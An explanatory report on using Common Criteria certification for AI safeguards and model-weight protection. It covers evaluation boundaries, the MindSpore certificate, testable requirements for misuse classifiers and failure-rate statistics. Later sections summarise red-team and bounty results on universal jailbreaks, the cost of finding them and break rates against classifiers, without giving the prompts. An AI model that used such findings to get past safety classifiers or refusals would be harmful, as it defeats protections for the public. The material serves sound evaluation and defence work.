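# Applying Common Criteria security evaluation to AI systems and the protection of model weights

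## What Common Criteria evaluation is and the case for using it on AI

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation (Common Criteria) is an international standard for checking security claims about hardware and software. An accredited laboratory examines a product against written requirements, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and a product that passes receives a certificate. Government agencies rely on these certificates when they buy firewalls, routers or operating systems whose internals they cannot practically inspect.

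*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard to 1994, when the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands merged three older sets of criteria. The merger spared vendors from repeating similar evaluations in each market. By March 2021, 31 governmental organisations had joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept certificates issued by other members. Seventeen issued certificates, and the other fourteen only recognised them.

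The current edition of the criteria, ISO/IEC 15408, dates from May 2026 and is formally titled *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). The companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the minimum steps an evaluator must perform. The revision mainly tidied terminology and corrected mistakes, so the general model in Common Criteria (2022) still applies. The participating governments publish that 2022 edition for free.

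### How a firewall gets its certificate

A firewall controls which traffic may pass between two networks. On 8 January 2025, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) validated SonicOS/X 7.0.1, software from the American firewall maker SonicWall, and the appliances that run it. NIAP runs the US scheme, meaning the body that oversees laboratories and issues or recognises certificates.

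The developer of such a product begins by drawing a boundary around the target of evaluation, which may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. Everything outside the boundary is the operational environment. For a firewall, the target might be the appliance and its operating software, and the environment might include the directory server that holds staff accounts and the locked room where the appliance stands.

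Next the developer writes the security target, the document the laboratory will judge the product against. It first defines the security problem, which is made up of the threats, the organisational rules that the product must enforce, and the assumptions about the environment. A threat consists of an agent, an asset and something harmful that the agent does to the asset. Sun and colleagues give the typical threat that an attacker may try to intercept the product's communications, and the typical assumption that the product is in a secure area that keeps unauthorised people away from it.

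The security target then divides the solution between the target and its environment, and expresses the target's share as security functional requirements. These are standardised statements of what the target must or must not do. The standard provides a catalogue of them in eleven classes, including cryptographic support, security audit, and identification and authentication. Authors fill in the blanks in these requirements, and may write an "extended" requirement in the same form where the catalogue has nothing suitable. The formal wording specifies exactly what the laboratory has to check and lets a buyer compare products whose makers describe them differently.

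A separate set of assurance requirements governs the evidence: which design documents the developer must hand over, how it controls versions, what tests the laboratory runs, and how hard the laboratory looks for weaknesses. This split reflects the difference between sufficiency and correctness. Security controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as described, and correct if they do work as described. Evaluators assess sufficiency by examining the security target and correctness by examining the product.

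Few firewall makers write all this from scratch. They can claim a protection profile, which is a reusable set of threats, assumptions and requirements for a category of products. SonicWall claimed the profile for network devices and add-on modules for firewalls, virtual private network gateways and intrusion prevention. Industry and government experts maintain these texts together. The international technical community for network devices (ND-iTC) issued version 2.0 of the firewall module in March 2026. An ND-iTC supporting document makes a list of test activities mandatory for anyone who claims the module.

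Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the laboratory stage from experience as an evaluator in the United States. The evaluator unpacks the device and follows the developer's guidance to put it in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings that the certificate will cover. Most of the testing that follows consists of provoking failure. The evaluator presents deliberately broken digital credentials and watches the network traffic to see whether the device rejects them for the right reason. The evaluator also offers the device one encryption option at a time and compares what it accepts with what the security target lists.

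Besides these scripted tests, the evaluation includes a vulnerability analysis, in which the evaluator searches for exploitable weaknesses and tries to break in. These attempts go up to a stated attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack needs. For a product evaluated against a profile, such as the firewall, the work is limited to searching public sources for known weaknesses and trying out those found, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge.

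The laboratory records its evidence and verdicts in an evaluation technical report for the scheme's reviewers. If they agree, the product gets its certificate. The security target and a short certification report become public, but the technical report does not. Patel estimates that the whole process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Graded levels and exact conformance

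The older of the two styles of evaluation in use grades how thoroughly a product is checked. An evaluation assurance level is a predefined package of assurance requirements, numbered from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more evidence and closer examination, but it does not mean the product is stronger. Two products at the same level must meet the same assurance requirements, but as Sun and colleagues point out, their security features may differ completely, so a product at EAL4 may protect its owner less well than one at EAL2. Levels can be used to rank two products only if both have the same security features and those features are the necessary ones. A developer may also choose its own functional requirements instead of using a protection profile. Combitech's *Current certifications* includes a multifactor authentication product at EAL3, under the 2022 edition, with no protection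 profile.

The United States no longer uses the levels, and NIAP instead requires exact conformance. A security target must contain all the requirements in the approved profile and no others, and every product in the category faces the same tests. The standard itself has included exact conformance since 2022, and it also allows two looser types. Strict conformance requires a security target to contain everything in the profile but lets it add more. Demonstrable conformance lets a developer solve the profile's problem in another way, provided the solution is equivalent or more restrictive.

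Patel describes a trade-off between exact conformance, which makes products in one category comparable, and the assurance levels, which offer graded depth. Exact conformance also depends on committees finishing their profiles. Japan's scheme, run by the agency IPA, had to extend its deadline for evaluations under the pre-2022 text because the new profiles were late. A profile can also fail to cover what a product mainly does. The laboratory atsec reports that NIAP now insists on profiles that cover a product's core functionality, meaning the main purpose for which its maker markets it.

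The choice between graded evaluation and exact conformance matters a good deal for a new kind of product such as an AI system. A developer could enter a graded evaluation now, but it would choose its own claims, which might be trivial. Exact conformance would prevent that, but a community would first have to agree on what to require and how to test it.

### What a certificate covers

In the Common Criteria, a pass means that the target of evaluation has met all the assurance requirements in its security target, which gives the specified level of assurance that it meets the functional requirements. The result applies only to the version and configuration evaluated, and only against that security target.

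A certified product may therefore still have serious vulnerabilities. Patel cites ROCA, a cryptographic flaw that researchers found in chips certified at high assurance levels, and a certified PIN-entry device that attackers could defeat with a small hole in the case and a paperclip. The certificate gives no assurance about features outside the evaluation boundary, even if customers use them more than anything inside it, or about the next software version, unless the scheme extends the certificate to that version.

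Assumptions need particular care because evaluators treat them as true and do not test them. If a firewall's security target leaves user authentication to the company's directory server, the strength of the login is an assumption. The standard also lets a developer who has no evidence about third-party components move them into the environment, with an objective that they work as intended. Similarly, evaluators check that the security target addresses the threats it lists, but the standard does not cover how the developer identified them.

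A buyer can therefore rely on the assurance only if the security problem in the document matches the buyer's own, the buyer's environment meets the stated conditions, and the administrators followed the evaluated guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page treats certification as one part of a wider risk assessment, alongside matters such as the vendor's reputation and the country of origin.

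### Weights, safeguards and the demand for evidence

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or account bans. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft controls for the highest of five grades of weight security. The research organisation RAND defined each grade by the class of attacker it should withstand. The ten families of controls include access control and system integrity, but also personnel security, physical protection and supply chains. Much of that list is hard to evaluate under Common Criteria, which has no criteria for administrative measures not directly related to a product's technical security functions.

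AI safeguards are measures that keep a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Some are ordinary software, such as identity checks and fixed filters. Others are learned safeguards, which get their behaviour from training instead of written rules. Examples are a model's tendency to refuse certain requests and a classifier (a second model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories) trained to spot misuse.

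AI developers hold most of the evidence about the security of their systems. A customer can try a few prompts, but cannot see who has access to the weights or how often a classifier misses. Common Criteria grew out of the same problem, since owners of valuable assets often lack the expertise to judge security controls and do not want to rely on the developer's word alone. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes a commercial case for standardised tests, arguing that they would let organisations compare AI systems for procurement and third-party risk assessment, and show regulators that they had taken due care. Cisco has an interest in this argument because it sells security products, and the argument does not measure demand for such tests.

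Standards bodies and agencies have begun to act on the idea. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), from the working group that maintains the standard, describes an exploratory project on evaluating AI that began in April 2024. The project has led to a planned document, ISO/IEC 26160, with AI-specific notes on the existing assurance requirements and possibly a new class of functional requirements for AI. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, launched a working group with evaluation laboratories in 2025. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), an abstract from the International Common Criteria Conference, the group has produced generic methods based on Common Criteria with some extensions. However, the same conference's programme lists a talk by an official of Italy's cybersecurity agency, ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications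 in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), on whether it still makes sense to certify products in the usual way.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using Common Criteria evaluation on AI rests on five premises, which the later sections test. If they hold, an independent evaluation can give outsiders good reason to believe a claim about a safeguard or the protection of model weights.

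1. The thing can be marked off. A firewall has a case and a version number. A chatbot service combines a model, instructions, filters, serving software and often someone else's cloud, and a change to any of them may change its behaviour. The ISO/IEC working group is studying whether AI and cloud systems fit the present idea of a target of evaluation at all.

2. The claim can be stated so that a test could show it false. If a security target lists twelve encryption options and the laboratory finds nine, the claim is false and nobody needs to argue about it. "The model refuses dangerous requests" is nothing like that until someone defines the requests, the conditions and the tolerable rate of failure. Patel thinks the difficulty runs deep, because profile-based testing works through lists, whereas a classifier's behaviour is a learned function that nobody can list.

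3. Testing can be tied to a stated attacker. No safeguard resists everyone, so a bare claim of resistance means little. The evaluator has to be able to say how much time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the tested attacks involved, and the resulting score has to bear some relation to what real attackers can do.

4. The evaluator is competent, independent and has access. Common Criteria itself sets no competence requirements for evaluators, and the companion standard that does so covers only basic knowledge of the method. Independence is in doubt wherever the developer chooses and pays the laboratory. With weights there is a further snag, since an evaluator who receives a copy becomes one more place from which a thief could take it.

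5. The verdict stays true long enough to be useful. The certificate database sec-certs' *Common Criteria* shows an American certificate from June 2026 that runs for two years and French ones that run for about five. A model gets a new version whenever its developer retrains it. If that happens every few weeks and an evaluation takes months, the laboratory will finish its work on a model that the developer has already replaced.

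The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the verdict becomes outdated too quickly, a certificate loses most of its value, but a developer that had written a proper security target would still have told outsiders which threats it had considered and what it had assumed. If no one can state a falsifiable claim, a laboratory has nothing to test. Such claims look easier to state for weight protection than for learned safeguards, because much of weight protection consists of servers, encryption modules and access rules, which closely resemble products that laboratories already evaluate. Fewer of those products resemble learned safeguards.

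## Deciding what part of an AI system is evaluated

The case for applying Common Criteria to AI assumes that someone can define the boundary of what is being evaluated. The standard allows a lot of freedom in setting that boundary, because a target of evaluation does not have to match a product that a company sells. Its examples include a cryptographic co-processor inside a chip, a database application without its remote client, and an entire local network with its terminals and servers. The main restriction is that nobody should present an evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

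Any part of a product that the developer leaves outside the boundary counts as operational environment. The evaluated configuration is the tested version and settings of the parts inside the boundary. An operating system can be entirely inside its boundary and still run outside its evaluated configuration, for instance if an administrator turns on an option that the evaluated guidance rules out. If the guidance allows several configurations, each must meet the requirements.

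Moving a component outside the evaluation boundary turns a claim the laboratory must check into an untested assumption. Evaluators can still object if the assumption is unrealistic for the type of product. The standard allows components to be excluded because checking everything may cost too much, and another evaluation may already have covered a component.

### Three boundaries around one chat service

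Suppose a company offers an online AI chat service with seven parts: the model weights, the inference servers that run the model, a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, an account system, and a cloud host that belongs to another company.

The company is worried about four threats. A user may jailbreak the model by wording a request to get dangerous help. A web page may contain hidden instructions that the model follows when the search tool fetches the page. One customer may read another's chats, and a thief may copy the weights.

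| Boundary | Threats the laboratory can test | What the security target assumes | Who could supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: weights and the minimum software to run them | Jailbreaks against the model's own refusals | Secure storage of the weights; working classifiers, tools and accounts; a trustworthy host | The developer |
| Serving stack: adds the inference servers, system prompt, classifiers and tools | Jailbreaks against all the layers together; hidden instructions; theft of weights through the servers' interfaces | Correct identification of users; a host that does not copy the servers' memory | The developer and the suppliers of any bought-in classifier, tool or server software |
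| Whole service: adds the account system and cloud host | All of these, plus access to other customers' chats and theft through the host's systems | Honest staff, guarded buildings and safe user devices | The developer, its suppliers and the cloud company |

The model alone is the easiest target of evaluation to define, because a developer can identify a weights file exactly by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. But a weights file cannot prevent copying, so the security target would have to rely entirely on the environment to counter theft. The test results also may not apply to the service, where classifiers may catch a request that the bare model would answer, and a tool may feed the model a kind of text that no tester tried. Evaluating only the model makes most sense when customers download it, because they supply the rest of the system themselves.

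The serving stack is closer to what a user deals with. Its evaluated configuration would fix the weights, the system prompt, the score at which each classifier blocks a message, and the list of enabled tools. The laboratory could then try to get a harmful answer through all the layers at once and test whether someone with access to an inference server can extract the weights. The evaluation would still have to assume that whoever controls the host machine is trustworthy, unless the weights ran in an enclave, a sealed area of a processor that the host's administrators cannot read.

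Evaluating the whole service would come closest to answering most customers' question, but the developer may be unable to get the evidence. The cloud company owns the design documents for its cloud and may see no reason to give them to a laboratory hired by one of its customers. Without that evidence, the cloud would go back into the environment under the standard's rule for third-party components. Even if the cloud company cooperated fully, some assumptions would remain, such as the standard's own example that administrators are not malicious. A customer might support that assumption with penalties in administrators' contracts, but evaluators do not check it.

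The 2022 edition lets evaluators examine some parts of a target more deeply than others. For example, they could examine the storage of the weights more closely than the search tool. However, the security target must then follow a combination of protection profiles written for that purpose, so a developer cannot set this up alone.

### The MindSpore certificate

At least one AI product, Huawei's MindSpore, already has a certificate, but its evaluation boundary leaves out a great deal. MindSpore is an open-source framework, a software library that programmers use to build, train and run neural networks. The Dutch scheme certified version 1.2 on 4 April 2022 at EAL2, the second-lowest level, with an added requirement for procedures to handle reported flaws. The certificate is active until 4 April 2027, according to sec-certs.

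Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) covers two functions. One generates adversarial samples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misclassify them. The other hardens an image classifier by retraining it on such samples. The only threat is an attacker who alters an image in this way. Huawei excluded applications that use MindSpore to train a model or run a trained one, although these are the main uses of a framework. It stated that the evaluation focused on general methods of attack and hardening, "not the individual models themselves".

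Huawei assumes that the computers are configured securely enough to keep attackers away from stored and transmitted assets. It also assumes that the application uses suitable defences, trusted training data and checks on the format of its inputs, and that nobody retrains the model while it is in use. The evaluation therefore does not cover stolen weights or poisoned training data.

The laboratory still did substantial work within these limits. *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) puts the evaluators' total test effort at six weeks. The evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests, attacked hardened models with samples from other AI frameworks, and found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

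The pass mark was low, though. In one of Huawei's tests, the image classifier ResNet50 classified none of the attacked images correctly before hardening and 43.55% of them correctly afterwards. The threshold for an effective defence was 34.84%, four-fifths of Huawei's own result. The certificate is good evidence that the hardening function works roughly as well as Huawei claims, but a hardened model may still misclassify more than half of the attacked images.

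### How scoping goes wrong

Patel describes three ways developers set the boundary badly. A boundary is too broad if it includes components the developer does not control, such as a bundled library from another company. The developer has then committed itself to design documents and test access that it cannot provide, and the evaluation stalls. The chat company would have this problem if it included its cloud host without first getting the host's agreement.

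A boundary is too narrow if it leaves out what customers rely on, even if the evaluation goes smoothly and the certificate is accurate. For example, a chat company could certify its account system and encryption, but customers would have no assurance about the model's answers.

Patel calls the remaining failure the subtlest because each decision behind it may be reasonable. A developer leaves one security function after another to the environment until little is left to evaluate. The chat company might rely on an outside login provider to identify users, on a supplier's classifier to screen messages, and on the cloud host to encrypt the weights. The boundary might still look large on a diagram, but most of the security would rest on assumptions.

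According to Patel, the usual cause is organisational. Marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, or a consultant looks for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. Either way, they set the scope before anyone has asked whether the developer can produce evidence for everything inside it. Changing the boundary late is expensive because much of the other work depends on it. For example, the public revision history of a 2015 security target in the Canadian scheme records that its boundary grew in response to the certifier's comments.

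Patel does not estimate how common these failures are, and the study's first-hand experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel suggests naming, before signing a contract, who will supply the design evidence and test access for each component. For an AI service, the company would then discover the problem with the cloud host before spending much money.

### Services that only the vendor runs

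A customer who installs certified software can reproduce the evaluated configuration. For example, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Common Criteria Certificate* for Oracle AI Database 26ai specifies release 23.26.0 with the October 2025 patches, running on Oracle Linux 8. Patel points out that customers of a hosted service have no configuration of their own to match to the evaluated one, because the vendor operates the only deployment and keeps changing it. They cannot set up the evaluated version or decline the next one, which matters even more if the vendor often updates its model.

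The US scheme has nonetheless certified a hosted service, Microsoft Intune, which organisations use to manage their staff's phones and apps. NIAP's *Microsoft Intune Validation Report* identifies the target as release 2411 of the service and a numbered version of an Android app, and dates the end of the evaluation to December 2024. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* for Intune covers only that release, but sec-certs lists it as valid for two years, until 31 December 2026. Any update Microsoft makes during that period moves its customers to a release that the laboratory did not test.

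Applus+ Laboratories, the group that owns the laboratory and sells such evaluations, describes this pilot in *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* (2025). The protection profile for device management mentioned cloud environments but had no cloud-specific requirements or tests, which complicated exact conformance. For some requirements, the evaluators needed approval for alternative tests or evidence.

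In February 2025 NIAP issued a policy on cloud services. It requires the hosting environment to have a separate authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and the vendor to list every third-party component by name, version and build number. An AI company could similarly have its serving stack evaluated and obtain separate evidence about the host. This would be more practical than including the host in the evaluation, and would give customers more assurance than simply assuming the host is secure.

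A proposal for database services would add the missing requirements. ICCC's *From DBMS to DBaaS* (2026), the abstract of a talk in September 2026, describes an emerging add-on to the profile for databases. The talk covers where to draw the boundary and how to divide responsibilities between the service provider and the underlying platform. It also covers reusable requirements for isolating customers from one another, encryption keys that customers control, and the integrity of audit logs. According to ICCC's programme, the speaker works for Oracle, which sells databases.

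A chat service also has to keep its customers' data apart and its logs intact, so part of this work could transfer. The requirement for customer-controlled keys would help less with weights, because the provider owns them and its servers need them in usable form. The abstract does not mention learned safeguards, which would need their own requirements. The database proposal also does not solve the basic problem that the service keeps changing. The CC in the Cloud working group, whose guidance the proposal applies, lists the need for rigid, static boundaries among the known gaps in evaluation methods.

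### The fear of narrow configurations

Critics fear that an AI developer will certify a small, well-behaved part of its system and let customers believe the whole system is secure. For this to happen, the developer must be free to choose the boundary of the evaluation and must gain from a narrow one. Serious harm must also be possible through the parts left out, and customers must fail to notice the omission.

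Developers can choose what part of a system is evaluated if they seek a graded evaluation without a protection profile, as Huawei did. They have much less freedom under exact conformance to a profile, so concern about their choice is a good reason to want profiles for AI products.

Developers also have an incentive to draw the boundary narrowly, since this saves money and excludes components that might fail the evaluation. But a developer may leave a component out because it cannot get the evidence needed to evaluate it, and an outsider will struggle to tell which reason applies.

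The point about harm is particularly strong for AI systems because attackers can target whatever lies outside the evaluation boundary. A thief who cannot extract the weights from an evaluated server can look for a backup copy or bribe an employee, and a user who cannot get past the model's refusals may succeed through a tool.

Defenders of certification can reply that the evaluation boundary is public, so customers can see what was excluded, although this works only if somebody reads the documents. Huawei's exclusions appear in the opening pages of its security target and again in the executive summary of the certification report. A developer that publishes no security target can leave out the same things without outsiders finding out. The 2026 ISO/IEC edition warns that evaluating irrelevant properties or using unsuitable methods can produce meaningless results, and it advises purchasers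 to consider what evaluators examined and how.

Patel believes that buyers rarely check the scope but has not measured how often they do. Patel also leaves open whether procurement staff would read a more informative certificate. The MindSpore case gives some reason for doubt. The certificate is one page long, the certification report 12 and the security target 42. Even a careful reader could be misled, because Huawei lists MindInsight, a tool for visualising training, as a component of the target of evaluation but elsewhere describes it as out of scope. Huawei also describes a module that protects the privacy of training data, but none of the functional requirements cover it.

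Marketing can obscure what was evaluated. The MindSpore project mentions the certificate in an article about Huawei's cloud service for reading text in images. The sentence about the certificate gives the assurance level and the scheme but not the scope, even though the evaluation excluded applications of this kind. However, the article also reports that the service passed a separate assessment under German criteria for AI cloud services.

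Most customers of a chat service would therefore be unlikely to learn about its evaluation boundary from a security target. Publication could still help if a few specialists read the document and told others. Researchers already analyse published certificates in bulk, and a regulator or a large corporate customer would have the resources to read a security target closely.

The scheme could also print the main exclusions on the certificate, and an inexpensive study could test whether that helps. Researchers could show one group of procurement staff a certificate for the chat service without the exclusions and another group a certificate with them, then ask both groups which of the service's seven parts the laboratory had examined. If the second group did no better, publishing the boundary would be a weak answer to the critics.

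## Writing learned safeguards as testable security requirements

After a developer defines the boundary of an AI service, the security target must state what the parts inside it have to do. The standard's catalogue already contains suitable wording for a login page, but not for a classifier meant to recognise requests for help with a weapon. Someone has to write that requirement so that a laboratory can show when the classifier fails to meet it.

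### How the standard builds a requirement

Common Criteria (2022) groups its catalogue of functional requirements into classes, families and components. In the code FDP_ACF.1, F stands for functional, DP for the class on protecting user data, and ACF for the family of access control functions, while 1 is the component's number within the family. A component has one or more elements, and an author who uses the component must include all of them.

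FDP_ACF.1 covers access control. Of its four elements, one names a policy and the attributes that decisions depend on, one gives the rules for allowing an operation, and two list exceptions that always grant or always deny access. The elements contain blanks, called assignments. To control which tools its model may use, the chat company could fill in the blank for the rules by stating that a model session may call a tool only if the customer's administrator has enabled that tool for the user's group. An evaluator can test this claim by disabling web search for one group and requesting a search from an account in that group. The claim is false if even one such call goes through.

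FDP_ACF.1 also depends on other components, including one that defines which users, objects and operations the policy covers. The author must include these components or justify leaving them out.

Authors can adapt a component in three other ways. In a selection, they choose from a list in the component. For example, the component on failed logins offers either a fixed number of attempts or a number that an administrator sets within a range. In an iteration, they use the same component more than once, perhaps for two encryption algorithms. In a refinement, they change the text, normally to make it stricter, for instance by replacing "authenticated" with "authenticated by username and password".

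If the catalogue has nothing suitable, or the fit would be very awkward, the author may define an extended component. The Common Criteria general model requires this component to be "clear, unambiguous and evaluable", meaning that someone can systematically demonstrate whether a product meets it. Once defined, it has the same standing as any other component. Under exact conformance, however, the protection profile would have to define it.

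### Safeguards that already fit

Many of an AI service's safeguards are ordinary software, and the catalogue covers them well. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Safeguard | Component | Completed requirement | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | FIA_UAU.2 | Users must log in before the service does anything else for them | The service answers a prompt from someone who has not logged in |
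| Login lockout | FIA_AFL.1 | After five failed logins, the service locks the account for an hour | A sixth guess gets a response |
| Rate limit | FRU_RSA.1 | No user may send more than 200 messages an hour | Message 201 gets an answer |
| Logging | FAU_GEN.1 | The service records the time, user, type and outcome of every blocked message | A blocked message leaves no record |
| Tool permissions | FDP_ACF.1 | A session may call only the tools enabled for the user's group | A session calls a disabled tool |

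The quota component in Common Criteria is meant to stop one user from taking up a whole resource. It also slows down an attacker who wants to try thousands of prompts, so an ordinary safeguard can make a learned one harder to defeat.

### Where the catalogue runs out

The components closest to a misuse classifier are those for analysing security logs. Most require the product to compare activity with fixed rules, listed warning signs or known sequences of events. FAU_SAA.2 instead requires it to keep a suspicion rating for each user and raise an alert when the rating passes a threshold. A developer could describe a misuse monitor in these terms, but the component sets no limit on how often the rating may be wrong.

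Another possibility is FDP_IFF.1, which allows or blocks the flow of information based on its attributes. The chat company could treat the classifier's score as an attribute of each answer and release only answers that score below 0.5. A laboratory could thoroughly test whether the service applies this rule, but the evaluation would not cover the learned part, which is how the classifier assigns scores. If the classifier gave a working weapon recipe a score of 0.1, the service could release the recipe and still meet the requirement.

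Patel objects that evaluators check a profile's claims item by item, but nobody can list what a classifier has learned. Patel adds that a classifier's behaviour changes whenever its weights do, and that people discover its typical failures instead of reading about them in a specification. Patel therefore finds it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should assert, or what test a profile could prescribe.

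Listing known attacks would not solve this, because attackers combine them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks for attacks on AI safeguards and counted more than 100 million distinct ways to combine them. Prescribed tests are weak against such combinations because, as Patel notes, they cover each option alone and rarely cover how options interact.

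The main reply to Patel is that a requirement can limit a measured quantity instead of listing behaviours. The catalogue already does this in places. Random number generators must meet "a defined quality metric", and one component limits how much information hidden channels may carry, while a stricter one bans them. Certified biometric products are a closer precedent because their requirements can include error rates.

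This reply shows that a requirement for a classifier is possible, but a classifier is harder to test than a random number generator. A generator's output does not depend on who requests it, whereas people search for messages that a misuse classifier gets wrong, so the classifier's failure rate depends on which messages it receives. A statistical requirement must therefore specify how the evaluator chooses the test messages.

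### Three wordings for a misuse classifier

The requirement could be an absolute prohibition, such as "The service shall not give operational help with making biological weapons." This wording is the easiest to refute, since one harmful answer is enough. But *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that all model safeguards are still vulnerable. (The institute is a government body that tests AI models, and its red team simulates attackers.) A laboratory with enough skill and time would probably fail every product, so a pass might only mean that the laboratory stopped looking before it found a harmful answer.

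A developer could also game the prohibition by defining "operational help" narrowly or by refusing every question about biology. To prevent blanket refusal, the security target would need a second requirement that limits how often the service refuses ordinary messages.

The evaluator must also be able to tell whether a safeguard prevented a harmful answer or the model lacked the knowledge to give one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the AI developer Anthropic, used a model without safeguards as the comparison. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many marking criteria as the unprotected model's answer.

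The requirement might set maximum error rates on a fixed test set. For example, no more than 2% of the attacks in a named collection may succeed, and the classifier may block no more than 0.1% of ordinary messages. Cunningham and colleagues ran almost this test on a classifier that reads the model's internal signals and needs little compute. They used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break safeguards, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. An evaluator with the same collection could repeat the count and refute a false claim.

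The result applies only to that collection, and a developer who has seen it can train on it. Cunningham and colleagues kept training data out of their test set by using only exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used for training. However, when they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the fewest successful attacks on that same test set. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference, but an evaluator should not accept a score that a developer obtained this way.

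A laboratory could keep its collection of attacks secret and replace it after each evaluation. It would also have to write new attacks, because developers patch public ones. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public attacks to work less well for this reason, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead.

A requirement could state how much effort a safeguard must withstand. For example, it could require that testers with a given level of skill and access find no universal jailbreak for biology within 40 hours. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. If a tester finds one within that time, the safeguard fails the requirement. This wording is the closest to the Common Criteria concept of attack potential, and it gives a buyer more information about real attackers than a score on old messages does.

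A developer could game a time-based requirement by hiring weak testers, counting hours generously or choosing a favourable domain. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the institute's red team took about five hours to break one model for a narrow category of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A claim that this model resists attack for five hours would be true but misleading unless it named the domain.

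### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a laboratory draws 3,000 harmful requests independently and at random from a large pool, and the service blocks them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If a laboratory runs about 3,000 trials and sees no failures, it can put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, at least 95% of tests of this size would show a failure. When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate limit.

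If the service then receives 10,000 harmful attempts a day from the same pool, the test result is compatible with up to about 10 successes a day, or roughly 3,600 a year. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Reducing the limit to one success a day would take about 30,000 clean trials, and one a year would take about 11 million. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

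A low failure rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If a safeguard fails 0.1% of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A quota of 100 messages a day would spread those attempts over ten days, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Attackers learn from each refusal and change the next message, so their chances may improve. Once they find a universal jailbreak, they can reuse and share it. If it worked on 75% of requests and everyone used it, 10,000 attempts a day would produce 7,500 successes instead of 10. The independence assumption can also fail in laboratory tests, because 3,000 rewordings of one request give much less information than 3,000 different requests.

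In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, working with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how much the choice of attacks matters. They tested four leading models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, using 1,000 random combinations of attack building blocks and 500 combinations guided by experts. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain.

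| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini, so a laboratory that tried only random combinations would have badly understated what a skilled attacker could do. Even the expert figures may be too low, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's answers and did not optimise the expert-guided set for any particular model.

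If the 1,000 random combinations were an even sample of the 100 million possible ones, finding no universal jailbreak among them would still allow about 0.3% of the total to work, which is 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues report the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search with their tools, which was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two models they could give only a lower limit, which FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts at more than $14,000. FAR.AI adds that this is "not a certificate of safety".

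### How deployed safeguards have held up

The most detailed public figures from a developer come from Anthropic's bounty programme, which pays outsiders to break its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk break if it drew harmful answers to more than five. The programme covered four successive designs.

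| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| A cheap first screen and a stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None |
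| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

The production version also flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, so it did not achieve its result by refusing everything.

These figures do not prove that the production version is the strongest. Even if the attempts had been independent, one break in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.024 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate observed for the previous generation. The attempts were not independent, because each participant was working towards a successful method, so hours of work are probably a better measure than the number of messages.

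The choice of testers matters too. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

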